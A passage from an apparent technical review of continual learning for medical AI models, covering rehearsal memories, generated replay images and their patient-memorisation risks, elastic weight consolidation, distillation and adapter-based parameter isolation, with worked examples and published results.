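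The game did not involve doctors or patients, and clinicians might be more careful when the stakes are higher, but they do not reliably reject bad advice. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which a systematically biased AI lowered their diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Showing them image-based explanations of the AI's answers did not significantly reduce the drop.

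Developers can train an updated model to keep its earlier strengths by giving extra weight to errors the old version did not make. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* tested this in simulated updates for three high-stakes fields and found a trade-off between compatibility and performance. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapted this weighting to individual users, since people who see different cases rely on different strengths of the model. The trade-off improved on average, but the benefit varied widely between users.

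A penalty on new mistakes works most naturally when a model gives definite answers, but many clinical models only rank patients by risk. *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility* (2023) therefore proposes a measure based on pairs of patients, one who has the condition and one who does not. It asks how many of the pairs that the old model ranked correctly are still in the right order with the new one:

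rank-based compatibility = pairs both models rank correctly ÷ pairs the old model ranks correctly

An updated model can have the same AUROC as the old one and still have a compatibility well below 1. Suppose both have an AUROC of 0.80, so each ranks 80 of 100 pairs correctly. The new model might correct all 20 of the old model's errors and make 20 new ones. It would then get right only 60 of the 80 pairs that the old model ranked correctly, giving a compatibility of 60/80, or 0.75. If both had an AUROC of 0.90, the lowest possible compatibility would be 80/90, or about 0.89. Better models therefore tend to be more compatible, but even when AUROC is good, an update can change which pairs are ranked correctly in many cases.

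In the paper, adding a penalty for incompatible rankings to the training loss produced models that were significantly more compatible with the old version but equally good at separating patients with and without the condition. Developers may therefore be able to avoid some disruption without giving up accuracy. But the compatibility measure is an average, like overall sensitivity, so developers would have to calculate it separately for small groups, such as the patients scanned on the old machine. To do that, they would need to keep some of those patients' cases.

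## Does rehearsing old cases prevent forgetting?

In medical experiments, rehearsal prevents most forgetting when the stored cases represent the earlier patients well. It usually performs somewhat worse than joint training on all the data at once, and it requires the developer to keep old patients' data or find a substitute.

### How rehearsal works

The developer keeps a collection of old labelled cases, called the memory. Each training batch combines new cases with some from the memory, so the loss measures errors on both. The developer also adds new cases to the memory for later updates. Once the memory is full, each added case replaces a stored one, chosen at random or by a rule.

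In the two-weight example, training on Hospital B alone left Hospital A's patients, who have both findings and are ill, with a score of 0.5 instead of 1. If the developer adds one stored patient from Hospital A to the new data, the loss becomes

(w₁ + w₂ − 1)² + w₁²

The first term is the squared error on the stored patient, and the second is the squared error on a Hospital B patient, who has only the first finding and is well. The loss is zero only at (0, 1), which is right for both hospitals.

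One stored patient is enough here because Hospital A's patients are all identical. Real patients vary, and a network can memorize the stored cases without staying accurate on others like them. *Rehearsal revealed* (2021) identifies this overfitting as one reason rehearsal falls short, and another is that the stored cases poorly approximate the full old data. *Practical Recommendations for Replay-based Continual Learning Methods* (2022) reports that the number of cases needed depends on the size of the dataset, the difficulty of the tasks and the number of classes.

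### Stored cases as limits on each update

Gradient Episodic Memory trains only on new cases and uses stored cases to check each update. The loss on each earlier task's stored cases may fall but should not rise. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato avoided training on the stored cases directly because they were concerned that it would cause overfitting.

To check an update, the method multiplies the gradient for the new cases by the gradient for each earlier task's stored cases, weight by weight, and adds up the results for each task. If a total is negative, the update would increase the loss on that task's stored cases, so the method replaces the new gradient with the closest one that gives no negative totals.

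The check has no effect until the model makes an error on a stored case. In the two-weight model, with updates of the same size as before, the first weight still falls from 0.5 to 0.4 at the first update. The next update would lower it further and increase the error on Hospital A's patient, so the method raises the second weight by as much as it lowers the first. This keeps Hospital A's score at 0.9, and training ends at (0, 0.9) instead of (0, 1). Smaller updates would bring the result closer to (0, 1). Lopez-Paz and Ranzato also add a small bias towards updates that reduce the old loss, which could recover the missing 0.1.

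The method matched joint training after five passes through each of the 20 sets of rotated digits, with an average accuracy of 89%. On a harder problem, in which a network learned 100 categories of photographs five at a time, accuracy was 49% with 200 stored photographs (two per category) and 65% with 5,120. The method also has to calculate a gradient for every earlier task at each update, so each update takes more computation as tasks accumulate.

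### Heart scans from four manufacturers

Perkonigg, Hofmanninger and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamic memory to alleviate catastrophic forgetting in continual learning with medical imaging*, tested rehearsal on archived images presented in a continuous stream. Their network outlined the heart's two ventricles and muscle on MRI slices. They first trained it on 1,120 slices from Siemens scanners, then on a stream of about 4,300 more. The stream changed gradually from Siemens to GE, then Philips, then Canon, and the training method was given no information about which scanner had produced each slice.

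The memory held 128 slices, about 3% of the stream. Once it was full, each new slice replaced the stored slice closest to it in style. To measure style, the researchers ran each slice through a separate network trained on everyday photographs and recorded which of the network's features tended to occur together. These patterns mostly capture texture and contrast, which differ between scanners. A new Canon slice would therefore tend to replace another Canon slice and leave the Siemens slices in place. Each training batch contained the new slices that the model did poorly on, topped up with random slices from the memory.

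The table gives the average Dice score for the three structures.

| Training method | Siemens | GE | Philips | Canon | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens slices only, no update | 0.797 | 0.763 | 0.792 | 0.763 | not applicable |
| Sequential fine-tuning | 0.781 | 0.726 | 0.789 | 0.848 | −0.018 |
| Memory with random replacement | 0.786 | 0.746 | 0.797 | 0.847 | −0.011 |
| Memory chosen by style | 0.802 | 0.762 | 0.807 | 0.840 | 0.000 |
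| Gradient Episodic Memory | 0.798 | 0.761 | 0.804 | 0.846 | −0.005 |
| Joint training | 0.822 | 0.798 | 0.823 | 0.852 | not applicable |

The style-based memory removed the average loss, but that loss, a backward transfer of −0.018, was far smaller than the losses in the hippocampus and X-ray experiments. The paper gives a spread of ±0.123 for this figure over five training runs. That may be a misprint, since the spread was below 0.01 for every other method.

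The original model already did fairly well on GE and Philips scans, so most of the benefit of updating came from the Canon scans. With the style-based memory, the GE score was almost the same after the update as before. Joint training did better on every scanner, by the widest margin on GE, which supplied only 720 slices of the stream. Larger memories, of up to 1,024 slices, improved the results, but joint training still did better. A memory of 64 slices was too small to represent all the scanners, and some forgetting returned.

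Rehearsal also did not prevent a temporary drop in performance on Siemens scans when GE slices first appeared. The style-based memory then helped the network recover.

### Lung nodules on CT

Perkonigg and colleagues repeated the experiment with a network that detects lung nodules, small growths that can be cancerous. The CT slices came from four groups that differed in scanner and in how software had reconstructed the images. They measured performance by average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model finds more nodules with fewer false detections.

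Sequential fine-tuning had a backward transfer of 0.000, so on average it caused no forgetting. Performance on the first three groups fell when images from the fourth arrived, but earlier gains had probably offset this drop. With the style-based memory, backward transfer was +0.030, so later training improved detection on the earlier groups on average. These averages are imprecise because two of the groups had only 26 and 18 test images.

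Choosing cases by style worked poorly on the fourth group, whose nodules averaged 6.0 mm across, compared with 8.3 mm in the first three groups. The style measure reflects an image's overall appearance, so it could not detect this change in the disease itself. The style-based memory scored 0.330 on the fourth group, below sequential fine-tuning (0.369) and random replacement (0.394).

### A test with severe forgetting

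In *Stable-Drift*, Theofilou, Thota and colleagues (2025) tested rehearsal in a setting where the network could lose much more accuracy. They trained it to recognise COVID-19 on chest CT scans from one hospital, then continued the training on scans from another. The rehearsal memory held 30,000 slices, about 10% of the first hospital's training data, and supplied half of each batch on average. The table shows the share of patients the network classified correctly.

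| Training method | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 94.2% | 88.2% |
| Sequential fine-tuning | 51.8% | 95.3% |
| Rehearsal, random slices | 92.2% | 90.7% |
| Rehearsal, most-changed slices from each patient | 92.5% | 93.8% |
| Rehearsal, most-changed slices overall | 82.0% | 91.7% |

Random rehearsal prevented almost all of the forgetting but reduced accuracy somewhat at the second hospital. Accuracy there can be misleading, because a model that called everyone healthy would have scored 88.2%, the share of test patients who did not have COVID-19.

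The more elaborate methods selected cases that the network was likely to forget. Theofilou and colleagues trained a copy of the network on the second hospital's scans, with no protection against forgetting, and measured how far its internal representation of each old slice moved. They then stored the slices whose representations had moved most. Keeping up to 30 slices from each patient preserved slightly more accuracy at the first hospital than choosing slices at random, but the difference was about one patient in the test set. Choosing slices without regard to patient worked much worse, probably because a few difficult patients filled the memory.

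Selecting cases this way requires the developer to have all the old scans when the new ones arrive, because the method measures how training on the new scans changes the network's response to the old ones. A hospital that had already deleted most of its old scans could not use this method, though it could still use a random sample saved earlier.

### Why hospitals may be unable to keep old cases

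A small memory can still contain data from many patients. At 30 slices per patient, the memory in the COVID-19 experiment would hold scans from roughly 1,000 of the first hospital's 1,230 training patients. Storing a tenth of the images saves space but does little to reduce the number of people whose data the hospital must protect.

Keeping even a small store of raw scans may conflict with a hospital's rules on patient data, according to *Towards Modality-Agnostic Continual Domain-Incremental Brain Lesion Segmentation* (2026), although that paper relies on such a store. Sinhal, Sinhal and Sinhal (2026) write in *Federated Continual Learning for Privacy-Preserving Hospital Imaging Classification* that legal and practical limits often stop hospitals from keeping older images available for long.

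Patients can also withdraw consent. The hospital can then delete the stored case, but the network's weights will still reflect earlier training on it. If many patients from one group withdraw, or their images reach the end of a retention period together, the next update will have fewer of that group's cases to rehearse, so the group will have less protection against forgetting.

Rehearsal is also harder when a model moves between hospitals. If a manufacturer trained a model at Hospital A and wants to update it at Hospital B, rehearsal requires putting cases from both hospitals in one place. Many developers use continual learning to avoid this kind of data sharing. A hospital that updates a model only on its own patients does not have this problem.

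Federated learning is a partial solution. Each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own computers and sends only the changed weights to a central server, which averages them. Each hospital can then keep its own set of old cases for rehearsal, so the images don't have to be moved, but the hospital still has to retain them.

### Storing representations instead of images

A hospital can store a network's internal representation of each case and delete the original. The sepsis method did this with first-layer outputs and had to keep that layer frozen, because a stored representation goes out of date if the layers that produced it change.

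Sinhal and colleagues reduced the stored data further by using prototypes. For each diagnosis, their method groups similar representations and keeps the centre of each group, or the real case nearest to it, up to 20 per hospital. It also stores the scores the network gave each prototype. During later training, it penalises the network if the final layer's scores for the prototypes change. This protects only the final layer directly, because the stored representations bypass the earlier layers. The full method therefore adds an EWC penalty on changes to important weights throughout the network.

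The test used chest X-rays from a single hospital, divided into four simulated sites. Each site trained a model to detect six findings, then two more, then another two. The table shows the average AUROC after the final task and the average drop from each task's best score, both in percentage points.

| Method | Final AUROC | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 80.4 | 9.7 |
| Prototypes | 84.3 | 4.1 |
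| EWC | 85.0 | 3.8 |
| Prototypes and EWC | 86.2 | 2.0 |
| Prototypes and EWC, with moderate privacy noise | 85.9 | 2.2 |
| Prototypes and EWC, with stronger privacy noise | 84.6 | 3.0 |
| Training on all the data | 86.8 | 1.2 |

During training, the method caps each X-ray's contribution to an update and then adds random noise. This provides differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one X-ray can affect what the method releases. Moderate noise lowered AUROC by 0.3 points. Stronger noise lowered it by 1.6 points, and the full method then scored slightly below EWC alone but still forgot less.

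The guarantee covers what each hospital sends to the server, including updates and summaries of its prototypes. The hospital stores the prototypes themselves without added noise, and Sinhal and colleagues acknowledge that these may still reveal information about patients. They did not try to reconstruct X-rays from the prototypes. Other researchers have built attacks that recover sensitive data from a network's internal representations, so deleting the original images does not make stored representations anonymous.

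### Generating old cases

Developers can also train a second network to generate artificial cases that resemble the old ones. Most of the recent methods use a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise added to real images. Once trained, it can turn pure noise into a new image by removing the noise step by step. The hospital can then delete the real images and use generated ones for rehearsal.

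Harit and colleagues generated 256 images for each earlier task and combined rehearsal on them with EWC. On chest X-rays, the final AUROC was 0.851, compared with 0.802 for sequential fine-tuning and 0.869 for joint training. A rehearsal method that stored real images reached 0.838. Average accuracy on earlier tasks fell by 10.9 points with generated images and 13.8 with stored ones. That is about 21% less forgetting, although the reduction given in the paper's abstract is more than 30%. In a separate comparison, removing the generated images increased forgetting from 13.7 to 21.1 points, and removing EWC increased it to 18.9.

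Segmentation also needs an outline for each generated image. If the generator produces only images, the developer must get the outlines from the current network, which may already be forgetting how to draw them. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore generated images and outlines together in *C^2GR*. Adding noise to both at once tends to break the match between them, so the team also trained the generator to restore a noisy image using its clean outline, and a noisy outline using its clean image.

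One network learned 20 tasks in sequence, from outlining parts of the retina to finding skin lesions. Its average Dice score at the end was 0.84, compared with 0.25 for sequential fine-tuning and 0.86 for joint training. Generating only images gave 0.76, and a method that stored real data gave 0.77.

Li and colleagues generated as many cases for each old task as its original training set had contained, far more than a small memory could hold, so their result does not show that generated cases are better than real ones. Some losses were also larger than the average. On polyps in endoscopy images, the score was 0.79, compared with 0.88 for joint training.

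The generator is also a neural network, so it can forget too. It learns each new task while rehearsing on its own earlier output. By the end of the sequence, it has been retrained many times on generated images of the first task. Errors could build up over these rounds, and without the original images, nobody could compare the generated ones with them.

Language models can produce their own rehearsal data without a separate generator. In *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), researchers froze a copy of the model before each new task and used it to generate examples of earlier tasks. This eliminated forgetting in a simple experiment that did not involve medical data.

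*Forging a Dynamic Memory* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that lets a hospital rehearse old tasks without storing its patients' scans or generating synthetic ones. The method searches 18 million images and captions from published biomedical papers for images related to earlier tasks, then trains the updated model to match images with captions as its previous version did. But journals often print striking or unusual cases, so published images may differ from routine ones. They also cannot reproduce the quirks of a particular hospital's scanners.

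### Generated images can copy real patients

*Pioneering new paths*, a review of generative models in neurology, calls it a common misconception that synthetic data are inherently private. A generator can memorise a patient's scan and produce a near copy of it.

Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens in *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data*. They trained diffusion models on four sets of medical images, generated as many images as each training set contained, and used another network to search for copies, including rotated or flipped ones. They counted a generated image as a copy if it was more similar to a training image than 95% of the closest matches between training images and other real images were. On samples that a person had also checked, the search found 81% to 100% of the copies. The ranges in the table cover two generators.

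| Type of image | Training images | Training images memorised | Generated images that were copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary artery CT | 242 | 41–44% | 83–92% |
| Knee MRI | 904 | 40–48% | 76–87% |
| Brain MRI | 1,000 | 25–31% | 37–51% |
| X-ray | 10,000 | 33% | 55% |

Models copied less when they were smaller, had more training data or were trained on randomly altered images, and copied more when they were trained for longer. A different kind of generator produced X-rays of reasonable quality with essentially no copies. The rate of copying also varied by type of scan. In *RELICT-NI*, raters judged 90% of generated head CT scans to be replicas of real ones, but only 10% of generated scans of the brain's blood vessels.

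Dar and colleagues studied generators meant for sharing data, and those built for rehearsal might copy real scans either more or less often. Good rehearsal results don't show whether a generator copies, because a perfect copy of an old scan is as useful for training as the original. Harit and colleagues describe their method as preserving privacy, but did not test whether its generated X-rays copied real ones.

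A generator that has copied patients' scans exposes little that is new if it stays inside the hospital that holds the originals. If the hospital sends it to a manufacturer or another hospital, it may be sending patients' scans too. If the hospital was required to delete the originals, a generator that memorised them leaves the deletion incomplete. Removing names may not help, because the shape of the brain on an MRI scan can identify a person. *Auditing Patient Privacy in Medical Generative Models* (Scardace, Guarnera and colleagues, 2026) cites work that matched patients in this way with 100% accuracy.

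Developers can train a generator with differential privacy, but this usually makes the images worse. *Diagnostically Meaningful, Privacy-aware Synthetic Chest CT via Class-Conditional Latent Sampling* (2026) points out that the privacy guarantee covers only the images used to train the generator. Some systems also guide the generator with representations of other patients' scans, and the guarantee doesn't protect those patients.

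### Patients whom rehearsal leaves out

A small memory of stored cases can easily miss rare diseases. If a hospital stores 128 cases at random and 1% of its patients have a particular disease, there is about a 28% chance that the memory contains no case of it. If only one patient in 1,000 has the disease, that chance rises to about 88%. A memory of fixed size also has to cover more hospitals and scanners as updates accumulate. Split evenly, 128 cases provide 32 per scanner for four scanners, but only about six per scanner for 20.

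A variation on the two-weight example shows what can happen to a group left out of rehearsal. The model now uses a third finding, and Hospital A also has a few patients with a rare disease, who have findings 1 and 3 and are ill. Training from zero on all of Hospital A's patients gives weights of (2/3, 1/3, 1/3), so both the common and the rare patients correctly score 1. The developer then trains on Hospital B's patients, who have only finding 1 and are well, and rehearses only Hospital A's common patients.

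The weights end at (0, 1, 1/3). Hospital B's patients score 0 and Hospital A's common patients score 1, both correctly. The patients with the rare disease now score 1/3, the same as without rehearsal. The third weight had to rise for their score to recover, but none of the patients in training had finding 3. A test on only Hospital A's common patients would miss this failure.

Developers can reserve places in the memory for rare diseases, but only for those they have labeled. The selection method can also leave rare diseases underrepresented. Sinhal and colleagues, for example, made prototypes only from X-rays that the network had classified correctly, so a disease that the network usually missed would have few or no prototypes.

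Scardace and colleagues report that generators are more likely to memorise under-represented classes than common ones. Similarly, *Generating multi-pathological and multi-modal images and labels for brain MRI* found that generated tumours resembled training cases more closely than generated healthy anatomy did, because a tumour's shape and position are more distinctive. Using a generator for rehearsal may therefore put privacy most at risk for patients with rare conditions, whose cases most need rehearsing.

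Old labels can cause harm even when the memory includes the right patients. In Sinhal and colleagues' simulation, the sites did not label pneumonia until the second stage, so an X-ray stored during the first stage might show pneumonia but have no label for it. If the developer treats the missing label as negative, rehearsal will train the updated model to overlook the disease. Leaving pneumonia out of the loss for that X-ray avoids this, but the X-ray then helps preserve only the model's ability to detect the original six findings.

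The same problem arises when doctors change how they define or recognise a disease. Rehearsal pulls the model back towards the old definition, even if the update was meant to replace it. A radiologist can relabel a stored X-ray but cannot reliably relabel a prototype, because there is no image to look at.

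## Can old knowledge be protected inside the network?

Developers who cannot keep old patients' data have two main ways to protect what a network learned from it. Regularisation lets all the weights change but adds a penalty to the loss for harmful changes. Parameter isolation keeps the old weights fixed and trains extra ones for the new data.

In medical experiments, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), the best-known penalty, has often preserved little old knowledge and has sometimes done worse than no protection. Parameter isolation can preserve old performance exactly, but only if the system uses the right weights for each patient.

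### Old training as prior knowledge

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, derived EWC from Bayes' rule, which describes how new evidence changes the probability of a hypothesis. Here, each possible set of weights w is a hypothesis. A developer with data from both Hospital A and Hospital B would want the most probable weights given both datasets. Bayes' rule gives

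log p(w | A, B) = log p(B | w) + log p(w | A) − log p(B)

The term log p(B | w) measures how well the weights fit Hospital B's cases. It is the ordinary training loss with its sign reversed. The term log p(w | A) is the prior, which describes how probable each set of weights was after training on Hospital A alone. The last term doesn't depend on the weights, so training can ignore it.

Hospital A's data affect only the prior, so a developer who knew the prior exactly could delete Hospital A's records and still find the weights that joint training would have found.

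Nobody can calculate the exact prior for a large network, so EWC approximates it with a bell curve for each weight, centred on the weight's old value w\*. The curve is narrow for weights that mattered to the old predictions and wide for the rest. The logarithm of a bell curve is quadratic, so finding the most probable weights means minimising

new loss + (λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ(wᵢ − w\*ᵢ)²

Here Fᵢ is the importance of weight i, and λ sets how much the old data count relative to the new. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to springs that pull each weight back to its old value, with stiffer springs on the important weights.

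The importance F is the Fisher information. To calculate it for one weight, the developer measures how much the log-probability of each possible answer to an old case would change if the weight moved slightly, and squares the result. F is the average of these squares over all the old cases and answers, with each answer weighted by the probability the model gives it. Near a minimum of the old loss, F matches the loss's curvature, which determines how much damage a change to the weight does. The developer calculates F before deleting the old cases, and then needs to store only two numbers per weight.

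In the two-weight example, Hospital A's patients have both findings and should score 1, while Hospital B's have only finding 1 and should score 0. After training on Hospital A, the weights are (0.5, 0.5), and F is 2 for each. With λ = 1, training on Hospital B minimises

w₁² + (w₁ − 0.5)² + (w₂ − 0.5)²

The weights end at (0.25, 0.5), so Hospital A's patients score 0.75 instead of 1, and Hospital B's score 0.25 instead of 0. A larger λ would bring Hospital A's score closer to 1 but push Hospital B's further from 0. The two errors add up to 0.5 for any λ.

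EWC fails here because it treats each weight separately. The full table of Fisher information also records how pairs of weights interact, and here it would show that raising the second weight makes up for lowering the first. With the full table, the penalty would be (w₁ + w₂ − 1)², which equals Hospital A's old loss, and training would reach (0, 1), the right weights for both hospitals.

A full table for a network with a million weights would have a trillion entries, so developers normally keep only the diagonal, which has one entry per weight. If a single list of numbers can reproduce most of the table, as it can in the two-weight example, developers can store that list as a compromise. *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that this works for diffusion models, which some developers use to generate old cases for rehearsal.

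### When the importance scores are wrong

Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested EWC on handwritten digits, shuffling the pixels in a different fixed pattern for each task. An equal penalty on every weight preserved much of the network's performance on the first task but prevented it from learning the next one properly. With EWC, the network retained the first task and learned the next. In MedCL-Bench, the benchmark of medical text tasks, the equal penalty did better than EWC in every task order, so importance scores are useful only if they identify the right weights.

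They can fail when a model is too confident, according to *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (Liu and Chang, 2026). Many programs calculate F from the correct labels alone. A well-trained network already predicts those labels with near certainty, so small weight changes barely affect its loss, and F is close to zero even for essential weights. In the two-weight example, the model makes no error on Hospital A's patients, so this shortcut gives an F of exactly zero. EWC then gives no protection, and Hospital A's score falls to 0.5, as it does with sequential fine-tuning.

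Liu and Chang's remedy is to reverse the signs of the network's raw output scores while calculating F. A confident correct answer then counts as a large error, so the weights behind it get large importance values. They tested this on 100 categories of photographs, but not on medical images. The network learned 50 categories in the first stage and ten in each of five later stages. Final accuracy was 66%, compared with 11% for ordinary EWC. When the categories arrived five at a time from the start, accuracy fell to 17%, compared with 5% for ordinary EWC.

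van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, compared five ways of calculating F. On five pairs of photograph categories, EWC reached 84.9% accuracy with the exact calculation and 83.4% with the shortcut that is probably the most common. Without protection, accuracy was 69.5%. EWC clearly helped in this test, but the network always knew which pair of categories it was choosing between, which makes forgetting much easier to avoid.

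Penalties also accumulate over repeated updates. *NORACL* (2026) analyses EWC in a simplified network of fixed size and finds that the share of new information the network can store falls as a power law with the number of earlier tasks. A model that adapted well to its second hospital might therefore adapt poorly to its tenth.

### Holding the new model to the old one's answers

Distillation, another form of regularisation, protects a network's outputs instead of its weights. The developer keeps a copy of the old model, runs it on the new patients' images and records its answers. The new model then trains on both the doctors' labels and these recorded answers, with the loss

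error on the labels + λ × disagreement with the old model

In the two-weight example, the old model gives Hospital B's patients a score of 0.5. Their correct score is 0, so with λ = 1 the new model gives them a score halfway between the two, 0.25. The second weight stays at 0.5 because none of Hospital B's patients have finding 2. The weights end at (0.25, 0.5), the same as with EWC.

Distillation went wrong in this example partly because the old model was wrong about the new patients, which is often why a model is updated. The new patients also lacked a finding that the model needed for patients at Hospital A, so the old model's answers about the new patients could not contain information about how it used that finding.

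Distillation works better when the old model's predictions fill gaps in the new labels. In *Continual Learning for Domain Adaptation in Chest X-ray Classification*, Lenga, Schulz and Saalbach (2020) trained a network on X-rays from the Maryland centre and then on X-rays from Boston, the two sources used in the pneumothorax experiment. The Boston images had no labels for seven of the original findings, including hernia and fibrosis. They applied distillation only to those seven, so the old model's predictions never conflicted with a label.

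All the methods tested, including a simplified form of EWC, reached an average AUROC of 0.82 to 0.83 in Boston. Joint training performed best overall, and distillation performed almost as well without using any Maryland images. This is one of the more favourable results for regularisation in medicine.

### Learning one eye disease after another

The results are much worse when each update adds a disease. *Privacy-preserving continual learning methods for medical image classification* (Verma, Jin and colleagues, 2023) compared 12 methods that store no old cases. The study used archived optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which show cross-sections of the retina. The network first learned to tell healthy eyes from those with choroidal neovascularisation, an abnormal growth of blood vessels. It then learned diabetic macular oedema (swelling caused by diabetes) and finally drusen (small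 deposits under the retina).

The table shows accuracy on each stage's test scans at the end of training. The average gives each stage equal weight.

| Method | Stage 1: healthy or abnormal vessels | Stage 2: diabetic swelling | Stage 3: drusen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| EWC | 0% | 0% | 94% | 32% |
| Distillation | 1% | 39% | 95% | 45% |
| Synaptic Intelligence (a penalty like EWC's, with importance measured during training) | 63% | 15% | 53% | 44% |
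| Gradient Projection Memory (restricts the direction of weight changes) | 91% | 2% | 31% | 41% |
| Growing network | 61% | 38% | 30% | 43% |
| Generated old cases | 11% | 78% | 97% | 62% |
| Joint training | 99% | 97% | 75% | 91% |

With EWC, the final network was almost useless for everything except drusen. The last training stage contained no other condition, so a network could do well on it by labelling every scan as drusen. Penalising weight changes does little to prevent this, because training never requires the network to distinguish drusen from the earlier conditions.

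With some methods, the network instead had trouble learning new material. Gradient Projection Memory preserved most of what the network learned in the first stage but left it unable to learn much afterwards. Synaptic Intelligence had the least forgetting of any method, an average of 21 percentage points, partly because the network learned the second condition poorly and so had little of it to forget.

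Results also depended on the dataset. On slides of colon tissue, the growing network reached 67% accuracy, the best result apart from joint training's 89%. EWC and sequential fine-tuning both scored 29%.

### Collapse after a change in patients

EWC has also failed when the task stayed the same. In *A continually expandable foundation model for brain imaging*, Mamalakis, Jimenez-Mesa and colleagues (2026) trained a network to compress and reconstruct brain MRI scans. The network trained first on UK Biobank, a large population study of mostly healthy people, and then on four further groups in turn: healthy older people, people with neurodegenerative disease, a group covering development and psychiatric conditions, and adults with brain tumours.

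They measured reconstruction quality in decibels, where a fall of 10 means roughly ten times the squared error. After the tumour stage, the network trained with EWC scored 10.1, 8.3 and 13.2 decibels on the three earlier groups. The team's own method, which freezes the parts of the network that mattered most for earlier groups, scored 25.6, 18.5 and 19.3. Average forgetting was 10.2 decibels with EWC, 5.9 with no protection and 0.03 with the team's method.

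EWC looked more stable when the evaluation included the empty background around the brain. Its measured forgetting was then 3.2 decibels, compared with 4.8 for unprotected training, but it had learned the tumour scans poorly, scoring 19.3 decibels against 24.5. A large, easily reconstructed background can therefore hide serious errors in the reconstruction of the brain.

The results also depended on the measure, with EWC scoring slightly higher than the frozen network on structural similarity. The collapse in reconstruction had little effect on one diagnostic test, detecting Alzheimer's disease. Classifiers using the networks' internal features were right in 72% of cases after EWC or unprotected training, and in 74% with frozen parts. All of these tests were retrospective, and the team tried only one order of patient groups, with tumours last.

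### A version guided by medical language

Some researchers have tried to improve EWC by protecting different parts of a network to different degrees. Gao and Morel (2025), in *Prompt-Aware Adaptive Elastic Weight Consolidation for Continual Learning in Medical Vision-Language Models*, used a model that outlines whatever a written prompt describes, such as "polyp located in center". They sorted its weights into three groups by whether each weight responded most to words about appearance, location or medical meaning. Their method strengthens the penalty for changing weights when prompts contain more specialised terms, and weakens it for weights whose gradients vary widely between cases.

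The model learned five tasks in sequence, including outlining polyps, skin lesions and heart chambers. The paper's abstract reports that forgetting fell by up to 17.58%, but this is the best single result, for chest X-rays in one task order. In that case, the forgetting score fell from 49.3 to 31.7 percentage points.

The average benefit is harder to judge because the paper gives two different scores for unprotected training. In the task order with the most detailed results, the average Dice score was 0.74 with the new method, 0.72 with no protection and 0.65 with ordinary EWC, which did worse than no protection on four of the five datasets. The paper's overall comparison gives unprotected training a score of 0.62, which makes both methods look much more effective. Five separate models scored 0.79, better than any single model that learned the tasks in sequence.

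*MedCRP-CL* (2026) reports a similar gap for another series of medical segmentation tasks, with a Dice score of 0.57 for EWC and 0.78 for separate models.

### Choosing the penalty without old patients

A poor choice of λ could explain some of these failures. Verma and colleagues found that small changes to the strength of a penalty could lead to very different results. Developers normally choose such settings by trying several values and keeping the one that works best on held-out cases. If those cases include only new patients, developers will tend to choose too little protection. In the two-weight example, the error on Hospital B's patients is smallest when λ is zero, so the developer would switch EWC off.

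*High-dimensional Asymptotics of Generalization Performance in Continual Ridge Regression* (2025) analyses this problem in a simpler statistical model. The best regularization strength, λ, depends on errors across the whole sequence of tasks, including those that have not arrived yet. Cross-validation, the standard way to choose λ, may therefore not be valid.

Researchers often choose settings by trying many of them on the whole sequence of tasks and reporting the best result. *Hyperparameters in Continual Learning* (2024) points out that this is impossible in real use. *A continual learning survey* (2019) found that regularisation methods forgot less when researchers chose the settings using validation data from every task, and calls such results overoptimistic.

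More realistically, the developer can choose the settings on the first dataset, while it is still available. *Hyperparameter Selection in Continual Learning* (2024) found that this worked about as well as other realistic approaches on standard benchmarks. This method may still give the wrong λ for a later hospital whose patients are very different. Copying λ from another paper is no safer, since van de Ven found that the best value could differ by orders of magnitude depending on how a program calculated F.

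Hospital A could keep some labelled cases and test each candidate model on its own computers. The developer could then choose λ without seeing those cases, but the hospital would still have to store them. Even with good tests, strong protection can preserve the old model's mistakes. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, a 2026 review, warns that keeping a model too close to its earlier state can prevent an update from correcting a real mismatch with current patients.

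### Separate weights for new data

Parameter isolation avoids this trade-off by training separate weights for each hospital or task. If none of the weights that process a patient's scan have changed, the model's output for that scan cannot change.

In the two-weight example, the developer could keep Hospital A's weights at (0.5, 0.5) and store a separate change of (−0.5, 0) that is switched on only for Hospital B. Hospital A's patients would then correctly score 1 and Hospital B's would correctly score 0, a result that neither EWC nor distillation achieved.

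The simplest way to protect old knowledge is to keep a full network for every hospital. The developer saves each network unchanged and starts the next one from its weights, so the new network can benefit from earlier data. Gonzalez, Sakas and Mukhopadhyay (2020), in *What is Wrong with Continual Learning in Medical Image Segmentation?*, argue that researchers should compare every continual learning method with this one. In their experiments on prostate MRI, separate networks outperformed two popular continual learning methods. They also argue that hospitals rarely lack storage space, so saving it is a weak reason to accept a less accurate model.

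Adapters need less space. An adapter is a small set of trainable layers inserted into a frozen network. It typically compresses the network's features into a shorter list of numbers, expands them again and adds the result to the original features. In *CARL-CXR*, Kavitha, Zafar and colleagues (2026) used one adapter and one output layer for each of two chest X-ray datasets. The adapters, the output layers and the network that chose between them took up 2.3 megabytes in total, less than a thousandth of the size of the frozen network. In MedCL-Bench, adapters scored within a few points of joint training.

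Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) stores a compact change to existing weights. If a layer's weights form a table W, LoRA leaves W frozen and uses

W + BA

where B is a tall, narrow table and A is a short, wide one. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, W has a million entries. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, they have only 16,000 entries between them. The developer can store a separate B and A for each hospital.

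Other methods add blocks of neurons as new tasks arrive, which gives each task more room but makes the network larger. In Gao and Morel's comparison, one such network had 375 million weights after five tasks, compared with 150 million in the original.

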